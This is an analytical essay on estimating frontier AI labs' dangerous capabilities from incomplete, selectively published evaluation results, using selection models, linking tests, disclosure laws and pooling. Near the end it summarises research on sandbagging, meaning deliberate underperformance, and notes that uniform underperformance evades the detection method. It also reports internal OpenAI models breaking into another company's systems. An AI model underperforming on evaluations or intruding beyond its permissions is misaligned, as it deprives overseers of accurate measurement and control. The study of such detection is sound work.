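| −0.5 | 50%, 31%, 16% | −0.49 | 5% |
| 0 | 31%, 31%, 31% | 0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16%, 31%, 50% | 0.49 | 29% |

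Given the same empty report, the estimated probability that lab D is above the danger threshold can therefore be six times as high under one assumption about the lab's behavior as under another.

An analyst can't tell from Lab D's report which assumption is right. Averaged over the prior, the probability that the lab publishes nothing is 33% whether γ is 0.5 or −0.5, so seeing the omission doesn't change the odds between the two. An analyst who thinks them equally likely gets a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1.05 and a 17% chance that the lab is above the threshold. This is almost the same as the prior, which is reasonable when the analyst has no idea why the lab didn't publish.

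Collecting more labs' scores does little to reveal the sign of γ, because the analyst usually has to estimate the true average of all labs from the published scores themselves. If that average were known to be 0, the labs that published would average −0.24 with γ at 0.5 and 0.24 with γ at −0.5, and the sign would soon be obvious. When the average is unknown, the only trace of selection is a slight skew in the distribution of published capabilities. The skewness is about 0.03 in absolute value, and the analyst would need roughly 30,000 scores before it exceeded twice its standard error. Even then, the conclusion would depend on the assumption that capabilities across all labs are exactly normally distributed.

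### When omission depends on the unseen score

A developer doesn't know its model's true capability either, so it is often more realistic to let omission depend on the test result:

P(omitted | θ) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(omitted | y)

where the sum runs over every score y that the model could have got. Suppose lab D always runs the 50-question test and withholds any score above 70%. The omission is then a one-sided range, like lab B's "above 50%" but with a higher limit. The posterior mean is 1.33, and the chance of being above the threshold is 71%.

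Nobody would know a lab's rule that precisely. Suppose lab D has a 25% chance of never running the test, whatever its capability, and applies the same rule if it does run the test. About 38% of omissions would then hide a high score, so the mean would fall to 0.51 and the chance of being above the threshold to 37%. An analyst can extend this to all the reasons in the table by giving each one a probability and its own term. This takes more work than choosing γ, but the assumptions are easier to debate. People who follow AI companies may have useful views on how often a lab skips a test, but almost certainly have none on γ.

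### The pattern-mixture alternative

The selection model divides the joint probability into p(θ) × P(omitted | θ). A pattern-mixture model divides it the other way, into P(omitted) × p(θ | omitted), and the analyst states directly how unreported models differ from the rest. The simplest version moves lab D's prior by an amount δ:

θ | omitted ~ Normal(δ, 1)

With δ at 0.5, the chance that lab D is above the threshold is 31%, close to the selection model's 29%. With δ at −0.5, it is 7%. The two approaches can describe much the same beliefs, and neither δ nor γ can be identified from reports.

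The pattern-mixture model makes its assumption easier to see. With the selection model, fitting software will produce an estimate of γ with a margin of error, even though most of the information comes from the assumed shape of the prior. With the pattern-mixture model, the analyst has to choose δ, so readers can see that it was a choice and ask how large δ would have to be to change a decision. If a regulator would act at a 25% chance that lab D is above the threshold, a δ of 0.33 is enough. The selection model is more useful when the analyst knows something about how the lab decides what to report, or when one rule has to cover many labs and tests.

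The choice of δ also affects estimates for the whole industry. Labs A, B and C have chances of about 3%, 4% and 4% of being above the threshold. If the four labs are treated as independent, the chance that at least one is above it is 17% with δ at −0.5, 25% at 0 and 38% at 0.5. In the last two cases, the lab with no data contributes most of the risk, and more reports from the other three labs would hardly change that.

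### Corrections for publication bias

Researchers who combine published studies have a similar problem, because journals prefer striking results. Older corrections such as trim-and-fill add invented studies to balance a lopsided scatter of results. In 2019 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy instead proposed estimating how a study's probability of publication depends on its result, then using that estimate to correct the published findings.

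They gave two ways to estimate that probability. One uses systematic replications, in which researchers repeat a set of published studies and report every outcome. The other compares precise and imprecise studies. Without selection, the imprecise studies should show the same spread of results with more noise, so any other difference shows which results are missing. This method assumes that true effects are unrelated to precision, which looks doubtful for AI evaluations because the tests with the fewest tasks are often the expensive ones with the longest and hardest tasks. Replication suits AI evaluations better, because outside evaluators can retest a model regardless of what its developer published.

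The correction reweights the published results. Suppose labs are only a quarter as likely to publish a score above 70% as a lower one, and four of 20 published results are above 70%. Each of those four represents four times as many original results as a lower score, so the corrected share of high scores is 50% instead of 20%.

Lab A's estimate needs no such correction if its decision to publish depended only on its score, because the probability of publishing 31 correct answers was then the same at every level of capability and cancels out. Selection instead biases the results through the common mean, which is estimated only from labs that chose to publish. The list of expected reports at least shows which ones are missing, which gives a pooled model an advantage over most meta-analyses, where the number of missing studies is usually unknown.

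Developers can also choose which of their own test results to publish. If lab A had run five equivalent tests and published only the best result, that result would overstate its capability by 0.34 on average, which is more than the standard error of a single test. The correct measurement term would be the probability that the best of five results was 31, but it could be calculated only if the lab disclosed that it ran five tests.

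The Epoch Capabilities Index includes only available scores in its likelihood, which amounts to assuming that the others are missing at random. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report and that relying on those alone could bias the index. It therefore runs its own evaluations and adds scores from independent leaderboards, since both include results whatever the outcome.

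Adding outside results reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a developer tries ten benchmarks, each with an error of 0.5, and publishes its best four. The average of those four is about 0.45 too high. Adding four results from outside testers lowers that excess to about 0.22. Outside testing is also much easier for general benchmarks than for dangerous-capability tests, where outsiders may lack the questions, the laboratory experts or a version of the model without safeguards. The index also leaves out AI models with very few scores, which a pooled model of dangerous capabilities needs to include.

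### Evidence on why results are missing

Later disclosures are the easiest evidence about γ to get. Suppose the analyst considers γ equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and lab D, with the same cutpoint and judgment noise as lab C, eventually publishes a "below" verdict. The probability that γ is 0.5 falls from 50% to 43%. Google's late verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro is this kind of evidence, but a single case is weak evidence. Ten such verdicts from labs that behave alike would lower the probability to about 5%. But a company may publish a missing result sooner when it is reassuring, so late disclosures can also be a biased sample of the missing results.

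Outside testing avoids this if the evaluators choose the models. Tests like lab A's on eight randomly chosen unreported models would give an average with a standard error of 0.34, small enough to distinguish a true average of 0.49 from one of −0.49. But evaluators seldom get to choose. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment uses non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes it. Outside results can therefore be missing for the same reasons as internal ones.

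Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, might reveal more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models had broken into another company's systems, but the evaluators couldn't query the model involved.

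Neither assessment measured dangerous capabilities the way a system card does. But an evaluator with access to internal records could find out which tests a company had run, and so distinguish withheld results from tests that never took place. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments.

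### What the law requires developers to publish

An omitted result means something different when the developer had a legal duty to report it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its most extensive duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), by the time such a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

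SB 53 requires summaries, so a company can probably comply without publishing a score. The law covers only the assessments that the company's own framework calls for, and it doesn't require any particular test. It should still lead companies to publish verdicts in many cases where they would otherwise publish nothing. A company may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction where it can and keeps the full version for five years. These explanations help with estimation because the analyst can use them to identify which row of the table applies.

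Ziosi and co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies checking it. New York copied much of the design in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires nearly the same summaries and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to publish and $3 million for later ones. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, a broad power that California didn't give its own agency (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The regulator could perhaps use this power to require a standard form of report.

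The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow the code of practice or show compliance in another way. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of these models but have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public record may therefore remain thin even if every company complies.

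Suppose that before a law takes effect, labs omit 30% of results for innocent reasons, and a lab above the danger threshold conceals a further 10% of the results it would otherwise publish. An omission then raises the probability that a lab is above the threshold only from 16% to 19%. If the law cuts innocent omissions to 2% and leaves concealment unchanged, an omission raises that probability to 53%. A law with penalties should also reduce concealment, but even if it halved the rate, the probability would be 39%. An analyst should therefore not use the same value of γ before and after a duty begins. Nor should an analyst treat every later gap as concealment, since a company and its critics can disagree about what the duty covers, as the Astra dispute shows.

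### Stronger models held back from release

These publication duties begin when a company makes a model available to others. Lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Large developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. New York has a similar arrangement, but its regulator must agree to any other schedule. State officials may therefore know about capabilities that no public estimate includes.

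Leaving out unreleased models can change an estimate substantially. Suppose lab A has an internal model half a year ahead of the one it released. With the random walk's drift of 1.0 a year and σ of 0.4, the internal model's expected capability is 0.95, compared with 0.45 for the released model, and the standard deviation is 0.40 instead of 0.28. The internal model then has about a 45% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 3% for the released model. An analyst should state which model an estimate describes, because a regulator worried about misuse by customers may need the figure for the released model, while one worried about theft or accidents inside the company needs the figure for the internal model.

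Evidence about internal models occasionally becomes public. Charnock and colleagues cite outside tests of unreleased versions and of companies' best internal models, and METR's trend for Anthropic included some unreleased models. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra before releasing it. Such disclosures are probably more common when a company has something notable to report, so the analyst shouldn't treat them as a random sample of internal models.

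When a lab holds back a dangerous model, the public record also loses the reports that would show the model had crossed the threshold. If every lab released only models it judged to be below the threshold, every published verdict would be "below", however capable the internal models became. Outsiders would see a longer gap between releases, but a stalled lab would produce the same gap, so the analyst again faces two explanations that move the estimate in opposite directions. The analyst can include both by giving each month without a release its own term, with a probability that depends on the capability of the lab's best internal model. The direction of that dependence is as hard to learn from public reports as the sign of γ, and the confidential summaries are the most obvious place to find it.

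## Putting different developers on one scale

So far, lab A's 31 correct answers have counted as if every lab would run the same test in the same way. In practice, developers write many of their own tests and run public ones with their own prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. A developer's scores can therefore be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to capability. This error is the developer's reporting offset, written h. If a lab's offset is 0.5, its models look half a unit more capable than they are.

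### Why a lab's own tests can't reveal its offset

Let yᵢₖ be the score that lab i reports on test k, converted to the logit scale. If the test has slope 1, then apart from luck

yᵢₖ = θᵢ + hᵢ − Dₖ

Suppose each lab uses only its own tests. Choose any number c, add it to lab A's capability and subtract it from lab A's offset:

(θ_A + c) + (h_A − c) − Dₖ = θ_A + h_A − Dₖ

If no other lab uses lab A's tests, adding a constant c to lab A's capability and to the difficulty of all its tests leaves every predicted score the same. The reports fit equally well whether c is 0, 2 or −5. Four labs that test in isolation have at least one such free constant each, so the data are compatible with any ranking of the four.

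A quantity is identified if enough data of the available kind would determine it without help from the prior. Lab A's level isn't identified. Its progress is, as long as its offset stays fixed, because the constant then shifts both models' levels equally and leaves the rise of 0.81 between them unchanged.

A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate of lab A's level, because the prior limits how large the offset can be. Suppose the test's difficulty is known and the offset has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Lab A's posterior then has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.45 and 0.28 if the model has no offset. Its chance of being above the danger threshold is 10% instead of 3%. Even a test of unlimited length would reduce the posterior's standard deviation only to 0.45. Doubling the standard deviation of the offset's prior to 1 raises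 the chance of being above the threshold to 14%, so the estimate mostly reflects that prior.

### Links and anchors

A linking evaluation is a test that someone runs in the same way on models from two or more developers. Suppose an outside evaluator gives test X to the models of labs A and B. The evaluator has an offset too, h_E, but it applies to both models and cancels along with the difficulty:

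(θ_A + h_E − D_X) − (θ_B + h_E − D_X) = θ_A − θ_B

The difference between the two labs is now identified, whatever their own offsets are. If test X has 50 questions and both models score near 60%, the standard error of that difference is 0.41, and more private tests would not reduce it.

The analyst can also use links to estimate the offsets. If both labs have published scores on the same public test, those scores differ by θ_A − θ_B + h_A − h_B, and subtracting the linking result, θ_A − θ_B, leaves h_A − h_B. For a private test, the analyst can recover only the offset minus the difficulty, but that is enough to interpret the lab's later scores on the same test.

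A lab can create a link without showing anyone its questions. It runs its private test on its own model and on a reference model that anyone can download, whose capability is θ₀:

(θ_A + h_A − D) − (θ₀ + h_A − D) = θ_A − θ₀

If every lab tests the same reference model alongside its own, all the labs' models can be compared. The method fails if a lab spends weeks tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on the reference model, because the two scores then have different offsets.

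Once links connect all the labs, the analyst still has to set the scale's position and units. Assigning fixed values to two models does both, as Epoch AI does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The choice of these anchor models doesn't affect comparisons, but the danger threshold has to be on the same scale as the labs. A threshold defined as a score on test X would be on that scale, whereas the verbal definitions in developers' frameworks are not.

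### The network of labs and tests

Suppose all four labs now publish scores, and an outside evaluator has tested three of them. In this drawing, a line joins a lab to each test that its model has taken:

```
test 1 ─── A ─── test X ─── B ─── test 2
                   │
                   C ─── test 3

test 4 ─── D
```

If a second set of estimates fits every score as well as the first but puts lab A higher by c, test X must also be harder by c to keep lab A's predicted score the same. Labs B and C must then be higher by c to keep their predicted scores the same, so the gaps between A, B and C are equal in both sets. No chain of shared tests connects lab D to the others, so its capability estimate can change independently of theirs.

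Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for AI models and the software that runs them in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They stress that a prior can stabilize a weak comparison but can't replace a missing link. Their main dataset, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers nine benchmarks and 54 models, counting different reasoning settings as different models. The dataset is far from complete, but nine of the models appear on every benchmark and keep the network connected.

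Even when shared tests connect every lab, comparisons between distant labs can be imprecise because errors accumulate along the path between them. If labs A and B share one 50-question test, and labs B and C share another, the standard error of the gap between A and C is √(0.41² + 0.41²), or 0.58. Between the ends of a chain of four labs, it is 0.71. If one evaluator instead gives the same test to all four, every gap has a standard error of 0.41. A central evaluator therefore gives more precise comparisons overall than the same number of pairwise arrangements between neighbors.

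The benchmarks that link developers also differ in how informative they are. Hardy and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and found that the pooled rankings lost the most reliability without CORE-Bench Hard, a set of scientific programming tasks. That benchmark had the most runs and best separated strong models from weak ones. A test that every lab's model fails would link all the labs but give the analyst almost no information about how their models compare.

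### How thin the links are

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

That figure matters much less for comparing labs than for estimating the offsets. A leaderboard that tests everyone's models links their developers even if it is the only source for every score. But an analyst can measure a developer's offset directly only where the developer and an outsider have both tested the same model. The 1.8% with several reporters amounts to about 900 combinations, and only 180 of those had results from both a developer and a third party.

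Where several parties do report, they often disagree. Reuel and colleagues flagged any gap above 5%, and found such gaps in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same metric. The share was only 7.2% among all combinations with several reporters, so it depends heavily on which results count as comparable. The higher figure seems more relevant to offsets, since it covers separate organizations measuring the same thing.

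Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because the 5% limit is the same for short tests and long ones. Suppose two organizations run lab A's test on the same model, and repeated answers to a question have a correlation of 0.5. Their scores would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 47% of the time on a 50-question test, but only about 2% of the time on a 500-question test. On large benchmarks, most gaps of more than 5 points probably come from differences in how people ran the test.

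Outsiders can seldom find out how the test setups differed. Published results omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, in 93.9% of cases and the maximum answer length in 95.6%. In the 180 combinations reported by both developers and third parties, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat a test, and developers had filled in none. A pooled model has to estimate an offset as a single number because the analyst lacks the details that would explain it.

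Even deciding whether two results concern the same model takes work. Sources in the collection refer to one OpenAI model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Treating these names as three models loses a link between results, and merging two different models under one name links results that should be separate.

General benchmarks link developers better than dangerous-capability tests do. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in its overview. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests of language and common sense, but one is Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that xAI cited for Grok 4.20. Epoch also keeps each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, which slightly raises the scores of models that people have tried at many settings.

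Independent testing can't remove every offset. If a developer has trained a model to do well on a particular benchmark, the score will be high whoever runs the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the measured gap between open and closed models would be smaller than the real one.

### Scaffolds and contributors

On tasks that take many steps, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. Developers usually build their own scaffolds, so the scaffold's effect on scores becomes part of each lab's reporting offset. If every model used the same scaffold, a good one would raise all the scores, and its effect would cancel out of comparisons.

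Scaffolds can affect scores almost as much as models do. When Hardy and colleagues split up the variation in results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, differences between models on a given benchmark accounted for about 5.3% of the total, and differences between scaffolds for about 4.6%. Most of the rest came from how hard the tasks and benchmarks were. The scaffold figure is rough because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The models in this analysis ranged from weak to strong, and leading developers' models are probably closer together, so the choice of scaffold could easily decide which of two frontier models looks better.

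A scaffold can also suit one model more than another, and this effect remains even when every developer uses the same scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, although the 95% interval for the second figure runs from almost 0 to 0.58. A linking evaluation that uses a single scaffold therefore links developers' results imperfectly, and adding tasks hardly helps. On Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited supply of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models with more scaffolds would reduce the main source of error.

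Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above on all nine benchmarks. The analyst therefore has to decide whether θ describes the model or the system. For misuse, the relevant quantity is arguably the model's capability with the best scaffold an attacker could build. A developer's own scaffold may be closer to that than an outsider's generic one, so a positive offset in a developer's reports isn't always an exaggeration.

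Separating models from scaffolds seems to improve the estimates. The adjusted rankings had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four benchmarks not used in the fit, compared with 0.46 for simple averages. Each comparison used 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

*AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues' study of more than 4,000 leaderboard entries, found that the contributor who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. The contributor category is built from metadata and combines the source of a submission with its documentation, its availability and unrecorded differences in training, so the 9% is not a measure of reporting offsets. Better training data raises capability itself, so subtracting the whole contributor effect would remove real capability along with the reporting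 error, and the scores alone can't be used to separate the two.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has already tried to put its own tests and other developers' models on a single scale. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it introduced a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It used Epoch's method, which is based on item response theory, and fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

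Anthropic has many private test results for its own models, and Epoch has many public results for models from different developers, but only a few evaluations and models appear in both sets. Anthropic calls this connection sparse and therefore warns that AECI values are not directly comparable to Epoch's public index.

Anthropic built the index to measure its own rate of progress, and the weak connection matters little for that purpose. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, one before a chosen date and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates it used. Shifting the whole scale changes neither slope, and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

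Other problems don't cancel out. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position is uncertain, and the later slope depends heavily on that position. Anthropic drew its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the results depend on which of Anthropic's chosen benchmarks are included, but not how much they would change if someone else had chosen the benchmarks. Anthropic names its choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

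Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. After interviewing the people involved, it traced the gains it could identify to human researchers. Outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive and showed more only to external reviewers. The company also said that the slope reflects help from earlier models rather than from Mythos Preview, and that when it examined early claims of major AI contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power.

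Anthropic published the index values only as a chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, extracted the values and related them to METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The logarithm of the time horizon fitted a straight line against the index almost perfectly, and the line predicted horizons of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR could hardly have confirmed the first figure, since the longest task in its test suite was 30 hours. The close fit is also less impressive than it seems, because the index and the time horizon both rise steadily from one release to the next.

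The consultant also found a mistake in the anchor. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic had given that value to a later model with the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7. The error would not have affected the slope ratio or a prediction fitted to values from a single chart. It would have misled anyone who compared the chart with Epoch's public index, and they probably would not have noticed.

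An analyst can still use such a chart by treating each value as a + bθ plus a reading error, where a and b are unknown and specific to Anthropic. Two models that appear on both scales are enough to estimate a and b, but the error grows outside the range between them, and frontier models are always at the top of the scale, above most of the shared models. Suppose the two shared models are 20 index points apart and the position of each has a standard error of 1.5 points. For a new model 20 points above the stronger one, uncertainty in a and b alone adds an error of 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4 points.

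### What an election does for polls

Political scientists had the same problem with opinion polls. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), combined 66 polls by five organizations before the 2004 Australian election. He modeled each result as

poll result = αₜ + δⱼ + sampling error

where αₜ is the governing Coalition's true support on day t, and δⱼ is the "house effect" of polling organization j, the equivalent of a reporting offset. Support followed a random walk from day to day.

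Adding a constant to every αₜ and subtracting it from every δⱼ also leaves this model's predictions unchanged. Jackman ruled this out by requiring support on the last day to equal the actual election result, 52.74% of the vote between the two main parties. He writes that the model "unravels" without this constraint.

| Polling organization | Estimated house effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
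| ANU/ninemsn (internet) | −5.7 |
| Roy Morgan (mostly face to face) | −4.9 |
| Newspoll (telephone) | −2.9 |
| ACNielsen (telephone) | −1.1 |
| Galaxy (telephone) | +0.1 |

There is no obvious reason to expect AI developers' offsets to average zero, which would make the group right even if its members aren't. Assuming that they do would be a convenient substitute for an anchor, and Jackman made the same assumption about pollsters in a version written before the election. The house effects turned out to average −2.8, so the assumption would have put the Coalition at just under 50% on the day it won clearly. Pooling more polls would only have made the wrong estimate look more precise.

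Polling is also the easier case. All five organizations measured the same electorate, so the differences between their house effects could be identified without the election result, and only one constant was free. Each AI developer mostly measures its own models, so every developer without links has its own free constant. Dangerous capabilities also have no equivalent of an election that reveals the true value. Jackman proposed using his estimated house effects to correct polls in the next campaign. An analyst could reuse developers' offsets in the same way, but only while the developers' testing methods stayed the same. Jackman contacted all five pollsters to make sure their methods had not changed.

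### How V-Dem compares its experts

The Varieties of Democracy project, V-Dem, also has no election result to use as an anchor. It rates political conditions around the world, such as how free each country's media are, using the judgments of more than 4,200 country experts (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). According to the paper's abstract, about five experts rate each country in each year, working independently and choosing from ordered categories. One expert's "somewhat free" may be another's "mostly free". If every expert rated only one country, there would be no way to tell whether low ratings came from strict experts or an unfree country.

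V-Dem connects the experts in two ways. Some experts rate several countries, which links the groups as test X links labs A, B and C. Experts also rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical cases. Because everyone who rates a vignette reads the same description, a systematic difference between two experts' answers must come from how they use the scale. These overlaps show how strict the experts are relative to one another, but not whether they are too strict or too lenient as a group.

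Vignettes suit threshold verdicts well because a verdict cutpoint is the same kind of quantity as an expert's reading of a scale. Someone could write profiles of invented AI models, each with test scores and notes from expert reviewers, and ask every developer which level of its framework each profile would reach. If lab C's judgment noise is 0.5, its answers to ten profiles near its cutpoint would locate that cutpoint with a standard error of about 0.2. Developers would not have to reveal anything about their real models. However, a lab might judge an invented model more cautiously than a real product waiting for release, because the verdict on the invented model has no consequences for the lab.

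## When pooling developers helps and when it misleads

Evaluations that link the labs put their results on one scale, but the analyst must still decide how strongly to pull the labs' estimates toward each other. Pooling improves the estimates on average when labs differ unpredictably. It can make them worse when the differences are known in advance, and it can't correct an error that all the labs share.

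### The gain from borrowing

Suppose each lab takes a test that measures its capability with a sampling variance of 0.25, and true capabilities also vary between labs with a variance of 0.25. The shrinkage formula used earlier for slopes then gives equal weight to a lab's own result and the group mean, so each estimate moves halfway to the mean. This halves the random error, which cuts its variance to a quarter, or 0.0625. It also adds a bias equal to half the lab's true distance d from the mean. The expected squared errors are

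without pooling: 0.25

with halfway pooling: 0.0625 + d²/4

Pooling is better when d² is less than 0.75, which means when the lab's true capability is within 0.87 of the group mean.

| True distance from the group mean | Squared error without pooling | Squared error with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

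If capabilities follow a normal distribution, about 92% of labs are close enough to the group mean to benefit from pooling, and the average squared error across all labs falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.125. This assumes the group mean is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from only four labs, the average squared error is 0.156, still much lower than without pooling.

Pooling also corrects for luck in the highest score. A regulator will usually look first at the lab with that score, and that lab has probably been lucky. With four labs, the highest result is on average 0.73 above the group mean, but that lab's true capability is on average only 0.36 above it. Moving each result halfway toward the group mean removes this average difference.

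### Are the labs exchangeable?

These averages assume the labs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names wouldn't change the analyst's beliefs before reading any reports. Exchangeable labs can differ greatly in capability, as long as the analyst can't tell in advance which are stronger. Labs A, B, C and D meet this condition because only their letters distinguish them.

Real developers mostly don't meet this condition. An analyst usually knows roughly how much computing power a company has, whether it releases its models' weights, and how its previous models did. If that knowledge places lab A 1.5 above the group mean, halfway pooling makes the expected squared error of A's estimate two and a half times as large. The estimate will be 0.75 too low on average, so pooling will understate the capability of the lab most likely to cross the danger threshold. Correcting for luck doesn't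 justify lowering the estimate this way, because the analyst already had reason to expect A's lead.

Adding dissimilar labs also weakens pooling for every lab. Suppose an analyst starts with four leading labs whose capabilities have a variance of 0.25, then adds four weaker labs that average 2 units lower. The variance across all eight is 1.25, so each lab's own result gets 83% of the weight. The leading labs' average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.125 if the analyst had pooled only those four.

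Exchangeability is more plausible within the leading group. Those companies use similar methods and hardware, and their ranking is hard to predict, as Google's fall and partial recovery on Epoch AI's index showed. It seems reasonable to pool them together and give small developers a separate mean.

### An error that every lab shares

Now suppose every lab's reports understate its capability by 0.5, perhaps because they all have only a few weeks to test a model before release. The analyst tries to improve the estimate of the labs' average capability by adding more labs.

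| Labs | Standard error of the average | Shared bias | Typical total error | 95% intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 48% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1% |

Going from four labs to 25 reduces the standard error by more than half but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error barely falls. The interval narrows around the wrong value, so it contains the true average about half the time with four labs and almost never with 25.

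If the whole industry had always understated its results, nothing in the reports would reveal it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in individual AI models. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions on eight safety benchmarks, and instructed some models to underperform. When a model did badly only on certain kinds of question, its answers looked inconsistent, and the researchers caught 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 10% of honest ones. When a model did worse on all kinds of question, it looked like an ordinary model with a different ability. The researchers caught 84% of those runs, but only by comparing the model's ability with earlier records of the same model. An analyst studying an industry that had always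 understated its results would have no earlier honest record to use.

### Harder tests for stronger models

A reporting offset is a bias that differs between labs, and it does the most damage when it depends on capability. The choice of tests can create this dependence. A lab with a strong model learns little from an easy test, so it moves to harder ones, as Anthropic did when it stopped running its older tests of AI research ability.

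Suppose each lab picks a test whose difficulty is half its model's capability, and the analyst, who has no data linking the tests, treats them all as equally hard. A lab that is truly 1 unit above the mean will look only 0.5 above it. Because this choice of tests makes the labs look more alike, the apparent variance between them falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the shrinkage formula pools more strongly, giving the lab's own result a weight of only 0.2. The pooled estimate for that lab is then 0.1 above the mean, instead of the 0.5 that correct difficulties would have given.

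Anthropic's decision shows that the mechanism is real, but one case can't show how closely difficulty follows capability across the industry. The evidence is better that scores with the same name often come from different conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reran the rival models under a single setup, and 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. An analyst who pools such comparisons may mistake differences in setup for differences in capability.

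### Unequal effort

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by writing better prompts, giving it tools or letting it try again after a mistake. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. On a test with slope 1, those scores are 1.2 units apart, more than the distance between an average lab and the danger threshold. Two labs with identical models could therefore appear on opposite sides of the threshold because one put more work into elicitation.

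Much smaller choices can matter as well. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions by running them on ten models. One benchmark's software cut off answers at the first line break, so Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, returned nothing. Letting it finish, with enough room for the reasoning, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When they ran everything under one standard setup, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

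Changing how the software extracted the final answer moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. A developer would probably notice if its own model returned empty answers, but might not notice if a rival's did. Such faults should therefore lower rivals' scores more often than the developer's own, although the audit didn't test this.

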